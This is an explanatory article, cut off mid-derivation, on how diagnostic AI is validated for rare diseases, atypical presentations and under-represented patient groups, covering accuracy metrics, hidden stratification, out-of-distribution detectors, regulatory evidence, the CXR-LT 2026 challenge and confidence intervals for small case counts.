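# How clinical AI is tested on atypical presentations and rare conditions

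## How diagnostic AI is validated and why averages hide rare failures

Diagnostic AI is software that uses a patient's medical data, such as an X-ray, a photograph of a mole, a heart tracing or a written record, to estimate whether the patient has a particular disease. It computes a score, often between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning the disease is more likely. It then compares the score with a threshold that the manufacturer or hospital set beforehand. A score above the threshold triggers an alert, which might move a brain scan to the top of a radiologist's queue or lead a doctor to order a biopsy. A score below it usually changes nothing, so a patient whose disease the software misses waits in the ordinary queue or goes home.

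Manufacturers and researchers test diagnostic AI on patients whose diagnosis doctors already know. They report the results as averages over all the patients tested. A system with excellent averages can still fail people whose disease is rare or looks unusual, or whose bodies differ from those in the data the developers used.

### How an accuracy study runs

Investigators first gather patients, or stored scans, of the kind the system will meet in use. They establish each patient's true diagnosis by a reference standard, the method the study takes as correct, such as a biopsy, a genetic test or the agreed verdict of several experts. Then they run the software on the same patients and count how often its alarms match the true diagnoses. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calls validation internal when the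 patients belong to the population that supplied the development data, and external when they come from another place, period or setting. External validation is the harder test, and it is more informative for a hospital that had no part in building the system.

With one threshold, every patient lands in one of four cells. The numbers here are invented.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
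|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 950 | 900 | 1,850 |
| No alarm | 50 | 8,100 | 8,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Prevalence, the share of people who have the disease, is 1,000 in 10,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, 950 of 1,000, or 95%. The false-negative rate is the remaining 5%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system leaves unflagged, 8,100 of 9,000, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, 950 of 1,850, or 51%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people without the disease, 99.4%.

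Positive predictive value can fall sharply when a disease is rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If only 100 of 10,000 people have the disease, a system with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity raises 95 true alarms and 990 false ones, so about one alarm in eleven is real.

All of these figures except prevalence depend on the threshold, which developers choose deliberately. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* describes software that detects bleeding inside the skull. Its developers accepted lower specificity to reach a negative predictive value of 99.2%, because they intended the software to sort scans by urgency, not to make final diagnoses.

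The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on how patients are ranked, so it can be high for a system that is useless as configured. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would be flagged for advanced surgery at the 10% threshold that doctors often use.

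Any such figure also depends partly on chance, because a different sample of patients would have given a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. For ADNEX, tested on 894 women of whom 434 had a malignant tumour, the AUC was 0.91, with an interval from 0.89 to 0.93. The interval around a sensitivity depends on how many people in the study had the disease, regardless of how many healthy people were included. In the table, finding 950 of 1,000 cases gives a sensitivity of 95%, with an interval from roughly 93.5% to 96.2%. A study that found 19 of 20 cases would also report 95%, but with an interval from about 76% to 99%.

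### Four kinds of tail case

A tail case is an input that is rare either among the people doctors use a system on or in the data developers used to build it. Medicine has at least four kinds of tail case, and a test that works for one can be useless for another.

Retinoblastoma, a rare eye cancer of early childhood, affects roughly one newborn in 15,000 to 20,000. A single hospital may need years to collect enough cases for a test, so investigators have to pool cases from many hospitals. They also need many healthy children to measure the false-alarm rate, because at that frequency even a 1% rate produces 150 to 200 false alarms for every real tumour.

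An atypical presentation is a different problem, because the disease itself may be common. Hip fractures are common, but in some of them the bone has barely shifted and the X-ray looks almost normal. These cases are already in the archive, but they are labelled only "fracture", so someone has to go back and separate them from the obvious ones. The reference standard also has to be better than the same X-ray, such as a later CT or MRI scan. Otherwise, a fracture that the radiologists missed is recorded as "disease absent", and the software is marked correct when it misses the fracture too.

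People can have unusual anatomy without having a disease. About one person in 10,000 has the organs of the chest and abdomen in mirror image, with the heart on the right. That person may be healthy, or may have pneumonia like anyone else. A fair test therefore needs to include both healthy and ill people with this anatomy, and to count false alarms as carefully as missed diagnoses.

The last kind is a patient group that is scarce in the data but often not in the world. If developers collected most of their photographs from pale-skinned patients, a dark-skinned patient is a tail case for the software even in a clinic where most patients have dark skin. Many of the missing cases exist in other hospitals or other countries. Testers compare sensitivity and specificity between groups, which works only if somebody recorded each patient's group. The kinds can also overlap in one person. For example,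 a dark-skinned patient with a melanoma on the sole of the foot has an uncommon form of the disease and belongs to a group that many image collections lack.

### What a good average leaves room for

The invented table, with its sensitivity of 95%, would not show whether the system often misses a particular subtype of the disease. If 40 of the 1,000 patients with the disease (4%) had the subtype, the system could miss 20 of them and 30 of the other 960. Its sensitivity for those 960 would be 96.9%, and its overall sensitivity would still be 95%, with 50 misses in total. Patients with the subtype would make up 4% of the cases but 40% of the misses.

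The 40 patients with the subtype also have little effect on the average. If the system missed all 40, overall sensitivity would drop to 93%, and if it caught all 40, it would rise to 97%. A hospital comparing two products at 93% and 97% would probably attribute the gap to ordinary variation, even though one product could be finding every patient with the subtype and the other none.

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the worst that an average allows. If S is the overall sensitivity and x is the subgroup's share of the cases, the lowest possible sensitivity in the subgroup is

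1 − (1 − S) / x

and anything below zero counts as zero. With S at 95%, any subgroup that makes up 5% of the cases or less could have a sensitivity of zero. The same authors looked at a chest X-ray product whose published sensitivities averaged 84%. Women made up 47% of the patients on average, so their sensitivity could in principle be as low as 66%. For a group making up 14%, it could be nothing. These are limits of arithmetic, and nobody has shown that the product performs that badly for anyone. What they rule out is using the average as evidence that it does not.

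In practice, performance gaps between subgroups are usually smaller than the worst case, but they do occur. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted 643 fractures by type. The detector's sensitivity was 98.1% overall but 90.0% on the 38 subtle fractures, which made up 6% of the total and about a third of the misses. With only 38 cases, the confidence interval for the 90.0% figure is wide, roughly 76% to 96%, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its existence.

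Their second, more troubling case involves pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped around it, which doctors treat by putting a drain through the chest wall. In a large public collection of chest X-rays, 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set already showed a drain. A standard model had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 on images with a drain and 0.77 on images without one. The model had probably learned partly to spot the drain. Patients without a drain are the ones whose lives are in danger and who could benefit from an alarm, but only 20% of the pneumothorax images showed such patients.

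More recent work on stroke and brain bleeding suggests a similar pattern. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* cites a multi-centre evaluation in which software that looks for blocked brain arteries found over 87.3% of blockages in the first segment of the middle cerebral artery and 69.2% of those in the next segment. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, reports that commercial systems had a pooled sensitivity of 89.9% for bleeding inside the skull overall, 94.8% for bleeds within the brain tissue and 83.6% for subarachnoid bleeds, which spread over the brain's surface. The comparison for bleeding is weaker than the one for blocked arteries because the confidence intervals for the overall and subarachnoid figures overlap and the figures come from different sets of studies.

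Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such gaps. In the first, experts list the subtypes in advance and label every test case. This produced the hip-fracture result, but it finds only the subtypes that experts thought to list. In the second, a radiologist looks for patterns in the system's errors. This revealed the problem with missing drains, though a very rare subtype may produce too few errors to form a pattern. In the third, a clustering program groups the images by the features that the model computes, and people inspect the groups with the most errors. This worked well on the pneumothorax images, where drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, but it separated almost nothing on a set of bone X-rays. Finding these gaps is still difficult, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to record-keeping, because clinically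 important failures do not always correspond to the details that developers have on file.

Even with good labels, results for small groups are uncertain. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covers 45,602 women in 29 subgroups, 25 of which had fewer than 300 cancers. On images from one make of X-ray machine, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI than with human readers. That estimate was based on 35 cases, and its interval ranged from 14.3 points lower to no difference.

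### From accuracy study to market

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may go on sale, and it requires more evidence for riskier devices. Most AI devices count as moderate risk and take the 510(k) route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The manufacturer must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. In the European Union, a device needs a CE mark, which the manufacturer applies after showing that the device meets EU law. For all but the lowest-risk products, an independent assessor called a notified body normally has to agree first. All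 of these decisions concern the device's intended use, meaning the manufacturer's statement of which patients, users and decisions it is for. Walston and colleagues point out that neither FDA authorisation nor a CE mark shows that a product is safe and unbiased for a specific subgroup.

The FDA's list of AI devices had reached 1,614 by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Of these, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. None uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The true total is probably a little higher, because the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* leaves out devices until the agency publishes a summary of its decision.

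Very few of these devices have evidence that they benefit patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. It linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only three (0.2%) had a trial that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. The search relied on public registries and links in FDA summaries, so it could easily have missed trials that began after clearance. The true share may well be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change this conclusion.

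For most devices, the accuracy study is the main evidence, and the public often cannot see much of it. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the FDA's summaries for 691 devices and found sensitivity figures in 24% of them. The median study size, where given, was 300 people. Even if half the people in a study of that size had the disease, a subtype making up 4% of cases would account for six patients.

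## Choosing and collecting the unusual cases

A random sample from a hospital archive consists mostly of ordinary patients. If a condition affects one person in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 will probably include nobody who has it, and no later statistical method can make up for a kind of patient missing from the test set. Testers therefore have to decide beforehand which unusual cases matter, find them, and make sure each diagnosis is correct.

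### The intended use and the list of foreseeable cases

Choosing unusual cases starts with the product's intended use, because a case is unusual only in relation to the patients the product is for. Suppose software is intended to flag suspected pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays of adults in emergency departments, so that a radiologist reads those scans sooner. A premature baby clearly falls outside that use. A man who already has a chest drain falls within it, although flagging his scan does little for him. The intended use also excludes a tall, thin seventeen-year-old, but such patients will certainly turn up because a lung can collapse spontaneously in tall, thin young people.

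The next step is to list the unusual patients whose scans the software can be expected to process. A hazard analysis is a good start. Engineers and clinicians follow the scan from the X-ray machine to the radiologist's queue and ask at each step what could go wrong and how serious it would be. They might identify patients X-rayed lying down, in whom the escaped air collects at the front of the chest and is harder to see. Radiologists can add look-alikes, such as skin folds and bullae (large air pockets within the lung). Incident reports on similar products show what has already failed, but they omit misses that nobody noticed. Disease registries, the lists that hospitals or researchers keep of patients with a particular condition, show how often each form of a disease occurs.

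For each entry, the team should write down how common the case is, how a missed diagnosis or a false alarm would affect the patient, and why the software might get it wrong. Frequency alone is a poor guide to priority, because a form of the disease that makes up 1% of cases and kills within hours deserves more effort than a harmless variant that makes up 10%.

### Testing, excluding or declining

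The manufacturer can test the software on each case on the list, exclude the case in the labelling, or have the software detect it and give no answer. The choices for the invented pneumothorax product might look like this.

| Unusual case | Decision | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Small pneumothorax, no drain | Test | A CT scan that confirms the diagnosis |
| Patient lying down | Test | Enough cases from intensive care and trauma units |
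| Patient under 18 | Exclude | A correct date of birth in the image file, which the software checks |
| One lung removed | Decline | A detector that recognises this anatomy |
| Side view of the chest | Decline | A detector, or a reliable record of the view |

Exclusion is the easiest choice, and manufacturers use it widely. For example, the labelling of DermaSensor, a handheld device for checking suspicious skin lesions, excludes certain lesions and body sites. But an exclusion protects a patient only if the user or the software identifies the patient as excluded. An age limit is easy to apply because the patient's age is on file, but a rule such as "not for use in patients with rare lung diseases" is nearly useless because many of those patients have not yet been diagnosed.

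Exclusion can work badly even when the trait is as obvious as age. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, read the indications for use of 948 AI devices on the FDA's list as of November 2024. In 565 of them (60%), the statement did not mention patient age. Another 102 used general phrases such as "all ages", and only 42 specified ages between 0 and 17. US labelling rules for devices, unlike those for drugs, contain no instructions about age. A hospital that wants to avoid using an adult product on children often has no stated exclusion to follow.

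A label that includes children is not much better as evidence. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, cite an earlier count of 149 AI devices labelled for use in children. Manufacturers had included children in the validation data for 28 of them and had used only adults for 22. For the other 99, there was no information. (The count of 149 is probably higher than 42 because it includes labels such as "all ages".)

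The lack of data matters because AI systems trained on adults usually perform worse in children. Laborie and colleagues reviewed 20 studies that tested adult-trained imaging AI on children without adapting it, and 18 reported a drop in performance. Sensitivity for lung nodules was 68–100% in adults and 26–68% in children. Results were worst in children aged two or under for every type of task. Some of the studies used the same groups of children, so they are not fully independent, but the drop in performance is hard to doubt. *From Adults to Children* (2026) cites a pneumonia model whose AUC fell from 0.95 in adults to 0.82 in children. In 2022 the American College of Radiology warned that adult-trained triage tools could push children's urgent scans down the queue.

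#### How well software recognises what it does not know

A patient's file gives their age but doesn't show whether their disease is unfamiliar to the AI, so developers use out-of-distribution detectors to estimate whether an input differs from the main system's training data. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the software gives no answer and leaves the scan to a person. Recent evidence on these detectors is discouraging for rare and atypical cases.

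*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets, including microscope images of tumours, brain scans and frames from surgical videos. It focused mainly on inputs that resemble the training data but on which the main system is unreliable. For example, software trained only to tell Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing was given a brain scan showing a stroke.

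The simplest detector treats low confidence from the main system as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. On these similar-looking inputs, its AUC averaged 0.53, barely better than chance. If set to accept 95% of familiar images, it would also have accepted about 92% of the unfamiliar ones. This method fails when the main system is more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. For example, when one classifier trained to name surgical instruments answered "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images but 94% on images from robotic operations on pigs, which involved different instruments.

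The best detector compares the features that the main system computes at every stage of its processing with those of the training images. Its average AUC on the same kind of input was 0.96. It separated tumour images almost perfectly when they came from another species, scanner and institution, but did much worse when they showed a different type of human tumour and came from the familiar scanner and institution. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that it depends heavily on differences in how the images were made. This makes it less reliable for catching rare diseases, because a patient with a rare tumour usually goes through the same scanner as everyone else. The researchers also tuned the detectors on sample images from the same unfamiliar datasets, an advantage that a hospital could not give them.

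Detectors can also miss things that are easy to see. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained a skin-lesion classifier on photographs without ink marks or colour charts, then tested 40 detectors on photographs that had them. Most detectors did worse when the colour of the mark was unlike that of the lesion. One well-known method had an AUC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. The pattern remained when the researchers recoloured the charts by computer and left the rest of each photograph unchanged. The overlooked marks matter because the classifier's accuracy was 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower on those with black. The study tested marks on images, so it is only indirect evidence about unusual diseases.

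A detector can score very well if the test is easy. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy at telling brain MRI scans from unfamiliar images. The test used 50 of each, and the unfamiliar ones were photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures. Radiology departments need little help telling photographs from brain scans, and the paper acknowledges that brain CT scans or damaged MRI scans would be harder to detect.

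Newer models that write their answers in sentences do not necessarily decline to answer either. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers gave their radiology model an artificial X-ray containing an apple-shaped shadow. The model confidently called the shadow a prosthesis. A single image cannot show how often this happens, but every manufacturer could run this sort of test.

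Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some errors and flag some correct results. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) covers software that outlines organs and tumours. The software did well on some scans from unfamiliar sources and badly on some familiar ones, especially among kidney tumours and Covid cases. A familiar-looking scan with an atypical presentation can pass the detector and still get the wrong answer.

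A manufacturer that chooses "decline" therefore has to test the detector like any other part of the device, on the cases it is supposed to catch. The manufacturer needs to measure both the share of those cases that the detector stops and the share of ordinary patients that it turns away by mistake. The results should also include the declined patients. Suppose 100 people have the disease, and the software declines 20 of them and flags 76 of the other 80. Its sensitivity is 95% among the patients it answered for, but it has found only 76% of the people with the disease. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly a radiologist reads the 20 declined cases.

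### Subsets that nobody labelled

A list of unusual cases includes only those somebody thought of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets within a single label, on some of which a system may perform much worse. In their example, the label "pneumothorax" covered both patients treated with a chest drain and untreated patients. Positive predictive value was 0.90 for images with a drain and 0.60 for those without.

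They also suggested looking first at subsets that were small, had visually subtle signs, had poor labels, or lacked some irrelevant feature that usually accompanies the disease, because models were most likely to do poorly on these. Poor labels were a problem in a set of bone X-rays that the original readers had marked only "normal" or "abnormal". They had marked as abnormal just 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease that a radiologist later found. A model trained on those labels had an AUC of 0.76 for that subset and 0.91 overall.

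Each of the three search methods described earlier has drawbacks. Relabelling takes specialists' time, and the list of subtypes goes out of date when a new implant or treatment changes how the images look. Error review depends on one person noticing a pattern. Clustering needs less labour, but the version Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used considered only groups of more than 100 images, so it could not have isolated a subtype with only 20 images.

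Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used clustering to look for groups of images on which a model performs poorly. They trained one model to find enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and another to find malignant skin lesions, then divided the test images for each into 15 groups by appearance and by the model's predictions. On the X-rays, accuracy was about 90% for most groups but consistently below 60% for some. The usual comparison, by 20 recorded traits, had not revealed any group with accuracy that low. The groups did not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity, so a conventional fairness check would have missed the weak ones.

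On skin lesions, they found a group of 738 images, 721 benign and 17 malignant, on which the model was right only 5% of the time, or about 37 times. Even if all of those correct answers were for benign lesions, the model raised a false alarm on about 95% of the benign ones. The patients in this group were therefore mainly at risk of needless biopsies. A tester would next want to know how many of the 17 cancers the model found, which accuracy alone does not show.

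It is less clear that clustering can find rare subsets. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) planted known faults in chest X-ray classifiers and tested whether an automated search could find the affected images. In one experiment, they trained a model on very few side views of enlarged hearts. When the search used only the images, about 62% of its ten highest-ranked images belonged to the affected group, compared with 30% without any grouping. When it used only the information stored with each image, the figure rose to 91%, as expected, because that information includes the view. Stored information would be less help in finding subtle fractures, because image files don't record whether a fracture is subtle.

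The affected images also made up 20% of each test set, or 60 images in 300. Very few tail cases are that common. When the researchers planted wrong labels as the fault, the search with images alone did no better than the baseline, but results improved when they raised the affected share to 30%. A search that needs tens of examples may help with a moderately uncommon subtype, but if it finds nothing, that is weak evidence that there are no rarer faults.

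A group also has to mean something to a clinician before testers can act on it. *Beyond Metadata* criticises automatically discovered groups as often "clinically opaque". If a radiologist looks through a group on which the AI performs poorly and sees that all the patients have a curved spine, testers can collect more such cases and repeat the measurement. They need to repeat it because the worst of 15 groups will look bad partly by chance. If the radiologist sees nothing in common, the poor result is still a warning, but testers don't know which patients to recruit.

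### Gathering the cases

After deciding which cases they need, testers usually have to collect them from several hospitals. Many manufacturers disclose little about these sites. Lin and colleagues found the number or location of test sites for only 127 of 691 devices, with a median of four sites.

Adding sites can make test results misleading if each site supplies a different kind of patient. In the test reported in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 in a collection from the company iCAD. Two benign cases are too few to estimate specificity for the iCAD collection. A program that recognised the company's images and called them all malignant would also be right 447 times out of 449. This is a realistic risk, because *Limitations of Public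 Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models can identify which public dataset an X-ray came from with almost perfect accuracy. Every site should therefore supply people both with and without the disease, examined in the same way on the same machines.

Registries are often the quickest way to find cases of a rare condition, and some can lead testers to the original scans and biopsy results. But registries tend to over-represent patients who reached a specialist centre and got a firm diagnosis. Patients who died early or were never diagnosed are missing, and they may be the people the software was supposed to help. Benchmarks made from published case reports are also skewed, because journals prefer memorable cases.

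Testers usually have to use an enriched test set, in which the disease is more common than in the population. They can estimate sensitivity fairly from this set if the added cases resemble those seen in practice, but they cannot calculate positive predictive value directly from it because its prevalence is artificial. They also need to record how they chose the added cases, using a rule that someone else can check, such as "every confirmed case between January 2020 and December 2025", rather than "interesting cases from the teaching file".

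Privacy rules can make it slow to move images between hospitals. In federated testing, each hospital instead runs the same version of the software on its own patients and returns only the counts. This suits rare conditions, of which twenty hospitals may have three cases each. However, the central team cannot look at the images that the software missed. One hospital may also have confirmed its diagnoses by CT while another relied on the original report, so the team has to agree on definitions before testing starts. *DIsoN* (2025) applies a related idea to detection, comparing a hospital's case with the developer's training data by exchanging model parameters but no images. It cannot replace a federated test because it does not measure accuracy across hospitals.

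Synthetic images are useful for the narrower purpose of changing one feature while keeping everything else the same, as Anthony and colleagues did with their recoloured charts. Bissoto and colleagues similarly added artificial hospital tags to X-rays to check that clustering could find a fault whose cause they knew. Synthetic images are less suited to estimating sensitivity to a rare disease. A generator trained on 30 real tumours can mostly rearrange the features of those 30, so even 10,000 generated images provide evidence about only 30 patients.

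#### Spectrum bias

Even a large collection can mislead if its cases are easier or more severe than those met in practice, a problem called spectrum bias. It commonly arises because researchers reasonably want to be certain of each diagnosis. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* required a CT scan to confirm each diagnosis, which excluded patients who had only had an X-ray. The researchers acknowledge that this probably gave them more severe cases than usual. Severe cases are generally easier to see, which would raise sensitivity. But CT also reveals small pneumothoraces that nobody would have noticed on the X-ray, and including those would lower it. The net effect is uncertain, and a reader who saw only the headline figure would not know that case selection may have affected it.

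Severity can also differ between the training data and the test. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* describes a model that identified every image of diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) in its internal test but initially found none in 457 images from elsewhere. The training images mostly showed advanced disease, while the outside images included moderate disease. The colours also differed between the two collections, and correcting them restored part of the performance, so severity alone does not explain the failure. To separate the two causes, a tester would need mild and advanced cases from the same cameras.

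The choice of people without the disease matters just as much. If the comparison group consists of healthy volunteers, the test leaves out the look-alikes that cause false alarms in a clinic. A fair comparison group for pneumothorax would include people with bullae, skin folds and previous lung surgery, because emergency departments will scan such patients.

### Settling the correct diagnosis: CXR-LT 2026

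The last step is to establish the reference standard for each case, and a recent public competition shows how much depends on it. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026) invited teams to build systems for a long list of chest X-ray findings, most of them uncommon. One task covered 30 findings that the systems could learn from labelled examples. The other covered six findings whose labels the organisers withheld (enlarged lymph nodes, bullae, goitre, infarction, low bone density and scoliosis), so most systems had to work from written descriptions of them.

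The 142,928 training images came from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with labels taken from the original radiology reports. Labeling this way takes little work but introduces errors. An image was labeled negative for any finding missing from the report's labels, so an image with 30 negatives may not be normal. The test labels were clearly better because radiologists had reviewed the findings. However, they started from the findings in the original report and used the X-ray itself, with no independent check by CT, so something the original radiologist overlooked could still be missing.

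The organisers scored each finding by average precision. A system ranks all the test images from most to least likely to show the finding, and the score is high if the images that do show it are near the top. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of images with the finding, which is close to zero for a rare finding. These are the results for the 1,400 test images in the task with 30 findings.

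| Frequency of finding | Winning team | Range of the other five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Normal image | 0.873 | 0.780–0.870 |
| Common (over 10%) | 0.734 | 0.568–0.736 |
| Medium (1–10%) | 0.484 | 0.281–0.489 |
| Rare (0.1–1%) | 0.468 | 0.157–0.455 |
| Very rare (under 0.1%) | 0.826 | 0.038–0.381 |

Scores generally fall as findings get rarer, but the winner's score rises sharply in the last row. This rise doesn't show that the team has solved very rare findings. At a frequency of 0.1%, a finding would appear in only one or two of the 1,400 images. The last row averages six findings, one of which is hydropneumothorax, where both air and fluid surround the lung. The winner scored 1.000 on it, another team 0.167, and the remaining four 0.013 or less. We would expect these scores if only one image had the finding, because ranking that image first gives a score of 1 and ranking it sixth gives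 one sixth. The winner led the runner-up by 0.10 on the average of all 30 findings, and about a third of that lead came from hydropneumothorax, so probably from one X-ray.

The same row includes emphysema, a common lung disease, and pneumothorax, both of which are very rare in this dataset but not in the world. Frequency also doesn't fully determine difficulty. The winner scored 0.847 on hernias and only 0.129 on masses. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the 2024 edition of the competition in *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI*. They reported an AUC of 91% for their highest-scoring uncommon finding and 56% for infiltration, which can look much like pneumonia. One of their categories had six test images.

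The best team averaged 0.432 on the six withheld findings, with scores ranging from 0.878 for scoliosis to 0.023 for infarction, which appeared in only three test images. Its system ranked the images well but flagged very few of them at the fixed threshold. Its sensitivity there was 10%, the lowest of any team, compared with 49% for the runner-up.

#### What happened to the disputed cases

For the withheld findings, the organisers also wanted images from outside Spain. They used report labels to pick 159 candidates from a collection at the US National Institutes of Health, and two radiologists independently examined each one. Both confirmed a finding in 30 images, which the organisers kept. The two radiologists disagreed on 53, so a third, with 21 years of experience, reviewed those, confirming 49 and rejecting four. Neither of the first two had confirmed a finding in the remaining 76. The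 final test set had 79 images.

The organisers kept nearly all the disputed images, which make up 49 of the final 79. Under the common rule that the first two readers must agree, they would have had 30 images, all with findings clear enough for two people to spot independently. Any loss of difficulty must come mainly from the 76 images they removed. Some of those presumably had wrong labels and should have been excluded. Others may have shown a real finding that was too faint to confirm from one X-ray, but that the original radiologist knew about from an earlier scan or a CT. Nobody can separate the two groups without such a scan.

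Dong and colleagues think that the process may have favoured more obvious examples, and the results are consistent with this. All three teams scored higher on the outside images than on the Spanish ones (0.514 against 0.436 for the winner), the opposite of what one would normally expect. Other explanations are just as plausible. Scoliosis made up 80% of the Spanish test images and 35% of the American ones, and average precision depends on these proportions. The confidence intervals for the winner's two scores also overlap. Every image in the outside set had one of the six findings, so the test could not show how many false alarms the systems would raise among people with none of them.

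Discarding disputed cases can make the same software appear more sensitive. Suppose that 200 patients have a disease, and that experts agree at once on 160 of them and argue over 40. If the software finds 152 of the clear cases (95%) and 24 of the disputed ones (60%), its sensitivity is 88% over all 200, but 95% if the testers drop the disputed cases. The dropped patients are those for whom a second opinion would have been most useful.

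Testers do better when they keep disputed cases and seek stronger evidence, such as a biopsy, a later scan or the course of the illness. If none exists, an experienced panel can decide, and testers can report results separately for cases where everyone agreed and cases where they did not. Testers should still report how many cases remained undecidable and why they were left out.

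## Working out how many rare cases a test needs

The number of people in the test set who have the disease limits how precisely the test can measure sensitivity. Testers can count these people once they have settled each diagnosis, but ideally they work out how many they need before collecting any scans.

### What a given number of cases can show

For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval. If the software finds a share p of n cases, the limits of the interval are

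[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table applies the formula to software that finds about 90% of the cases, and then to software that finds all of them.

| Cases | Found | 95% interval for sensitivity | Lower limit if the software finds every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 59.6%–98.2% | 72.2% |
| 50 | 45 | 78.6%–95.7% | 92.9% |
| 139 | 125 | 83.8%–93.9% | 97.3% |
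| 500 | 450 | 87.1%–92.3% | 99.2% |

Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many cases. Some testers prefer the Clopper–Pearson ("exact") interval, which is usually a little wider because it guarantees at least 95% coverage. For 10 cases out of 10, its lower limit is 69.2%.

There is a shortcut for tests with no misses, called the rule of three. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of finding all n cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, so a test with no misses in n cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report no complications, for samples of more than 30. Finding 50 cases out of 50 leaves a possible miss rate of 6%, and a claim to miss fewer than 1% of cases needs about 300 cases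 without a miss. (The rule gives slightly better limits than the table because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.)

Even a very large study may include only a few cases of a rare disease. In *Diagnostic Yield of Newborn Screening for Biliary Atresia*, Harpavat, Garcia-Prats and colleagues (2020) used a blood test to screen 124,385 newborns for biliary atresia, a disease that blocks the bile ducts. The test caught all seven babies known to have the disease, but with so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity (the share of cases it catches) extends down to 65%.

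Hari Gopal, Zebda and colleagues (2024), in *Population-based screening strategies for biliary atresia in the newborn*, pooled five studies of this kind of blood test, with 662,141 babies in total. They reported a sensitivity of 100%, with a 95% interval from 100% to 100%. That interval comes from the Wald method, which takes p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of babies with the disease. When p is 1, the part after the ± is zero for any n. The disease affects between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 18,000 babies, so the five studies probably included between 37 and 83 cases. For that many cases, the lower limit of a Wilson interval would be between 91% and 96%. The blood test may well be excellent, but the data cannot rule out that it misses several per cent of cases.

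### The lowest sensitivity an average allows

The formula from Walston and colleagues for the lowest sensitivity a subgroup can have takes only two steps to derive. Suppose the subgroup makes up a share x of the cases and has sensitivity s, while everyone else with the disease has sensitivity r. The overall sensitivity S is then a weighted average:

S = x·s + (1 − x)·r

For a given S, s is lowest when the software finds every case outside the subgroup, so that r = 1. Solving for s gives

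s = 1 − (1 − S)/x

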